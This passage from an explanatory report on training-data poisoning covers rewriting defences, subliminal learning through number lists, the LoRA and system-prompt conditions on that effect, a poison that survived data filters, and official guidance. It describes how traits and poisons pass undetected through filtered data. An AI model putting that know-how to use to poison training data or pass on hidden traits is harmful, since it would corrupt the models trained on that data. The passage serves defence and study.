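The study of website comments tested rewriting on several kinds of planted text. Rewriting removed the signal from unnatural strings, including those meant to make a model produce gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. A faithful rewriter should preserve a claim, such as that one car brand is more comfortable than another, because it is part of the text's meaning. The faint pattern in a poisoned picture, by contrast, isn't part of what the picture shows. To remove false claims, the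 rewriter would have to check facts, and it might then replace the author's opinions with its own.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The model that rewrites the text could also pass on its own traits to the model trained on it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on another model's output can pick up a trait from it even if the output has no visible connection with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

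Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the same procedure with open models. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers without telling it about the animal. They then asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. In one set-up, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, even though a filter searching the training data for mentions of wolves would have found none.

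A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains how this is possible when teacher and student start from the same parameters θ₀. Suppose training has moved the teacher by a small step Δ. For an input x, its output changes by about JΔ, where J lists how much each output number changes with each parameter. The student is still at θ₀ and learns to imitate the teacher's output. If it reduces the squared difference between the two outputs, its first small step is

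η × JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · (η × JᵀJΔ) = η × ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, for any input x. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the teacher's trait came from a step of (0.1, 0.1). If the numbers the teacher writes depend only on the first parameter, imitating them moves the student in the direction (1, 0). The student gains part of the teacher's change, along with whatever else the first parameter influences, such as a preference for wolves. If the student had started with different parameter values, its first parameter might do something different.

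The theorem covers one small step and doesn't say how large the effect is. It also assumes a teacher whose parameters have changed, while the teacher in the wolf experiment only had different instructions. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is fine-tuned. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that leaves a table of weights W₀ fixed and trains only a correction to it:

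W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

Here α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. For a table of 1,000 × 1,000 weights and a rank of 8, the trainer adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's question. The table shows how often students mentioned wolves at a rank of 32.

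| System prompt in fine-tuning | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen …" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT …" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

In every column, the student fine-tuned with the same prompt has the highest figure. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit behaviour. Their explanation may not cover commercial models, since Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models and the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

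The theorem suggests that a curator choose a rewriter that doesn't share its starting parameters with the model she wants to train. This condition is met automatically when she pretrains a model from new random parameters, but not when she fine-tunes a model on text from another version of itself.

Deliberate poison can be more robust. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that a poison in fine-tuning sets survived eleven data-level defences, though by default every example in those sets was poisoned. The paper recommends adding audits after training and white-box methods, which examine a model's internal calculations.

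### Official guidance

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the joint guidance on 22 May 2025 and encouraged defence suppliers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. Besides hashes and source records, the NSA and its partners recommend that buyers ask for certificates stating that the datasets and models they buy contain no known compromised data. If a database fails its certificate check before training, the trainer should stop and audit it.

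For web crawls, they suggest relying on consensus, for instance by trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This is harder with text, because few honest authors write the same sentence, while an attacker can use software to post it on thousands of pages. They advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now. Few developers of language models could follow that advice, since Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3.

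They also recommend adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. Results that Souly and colleagues published later that year suggest that dilution does little against a backdoor. The guidance describes the removal of malicious data at web scale as "a best-effort endeavor". It prescribes no exact filtering method, but calls for developers to provide test results showing that their filters work.

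Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data. The article lets them choose the method, and it doesn't apply to a language model merely because the model is large. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.
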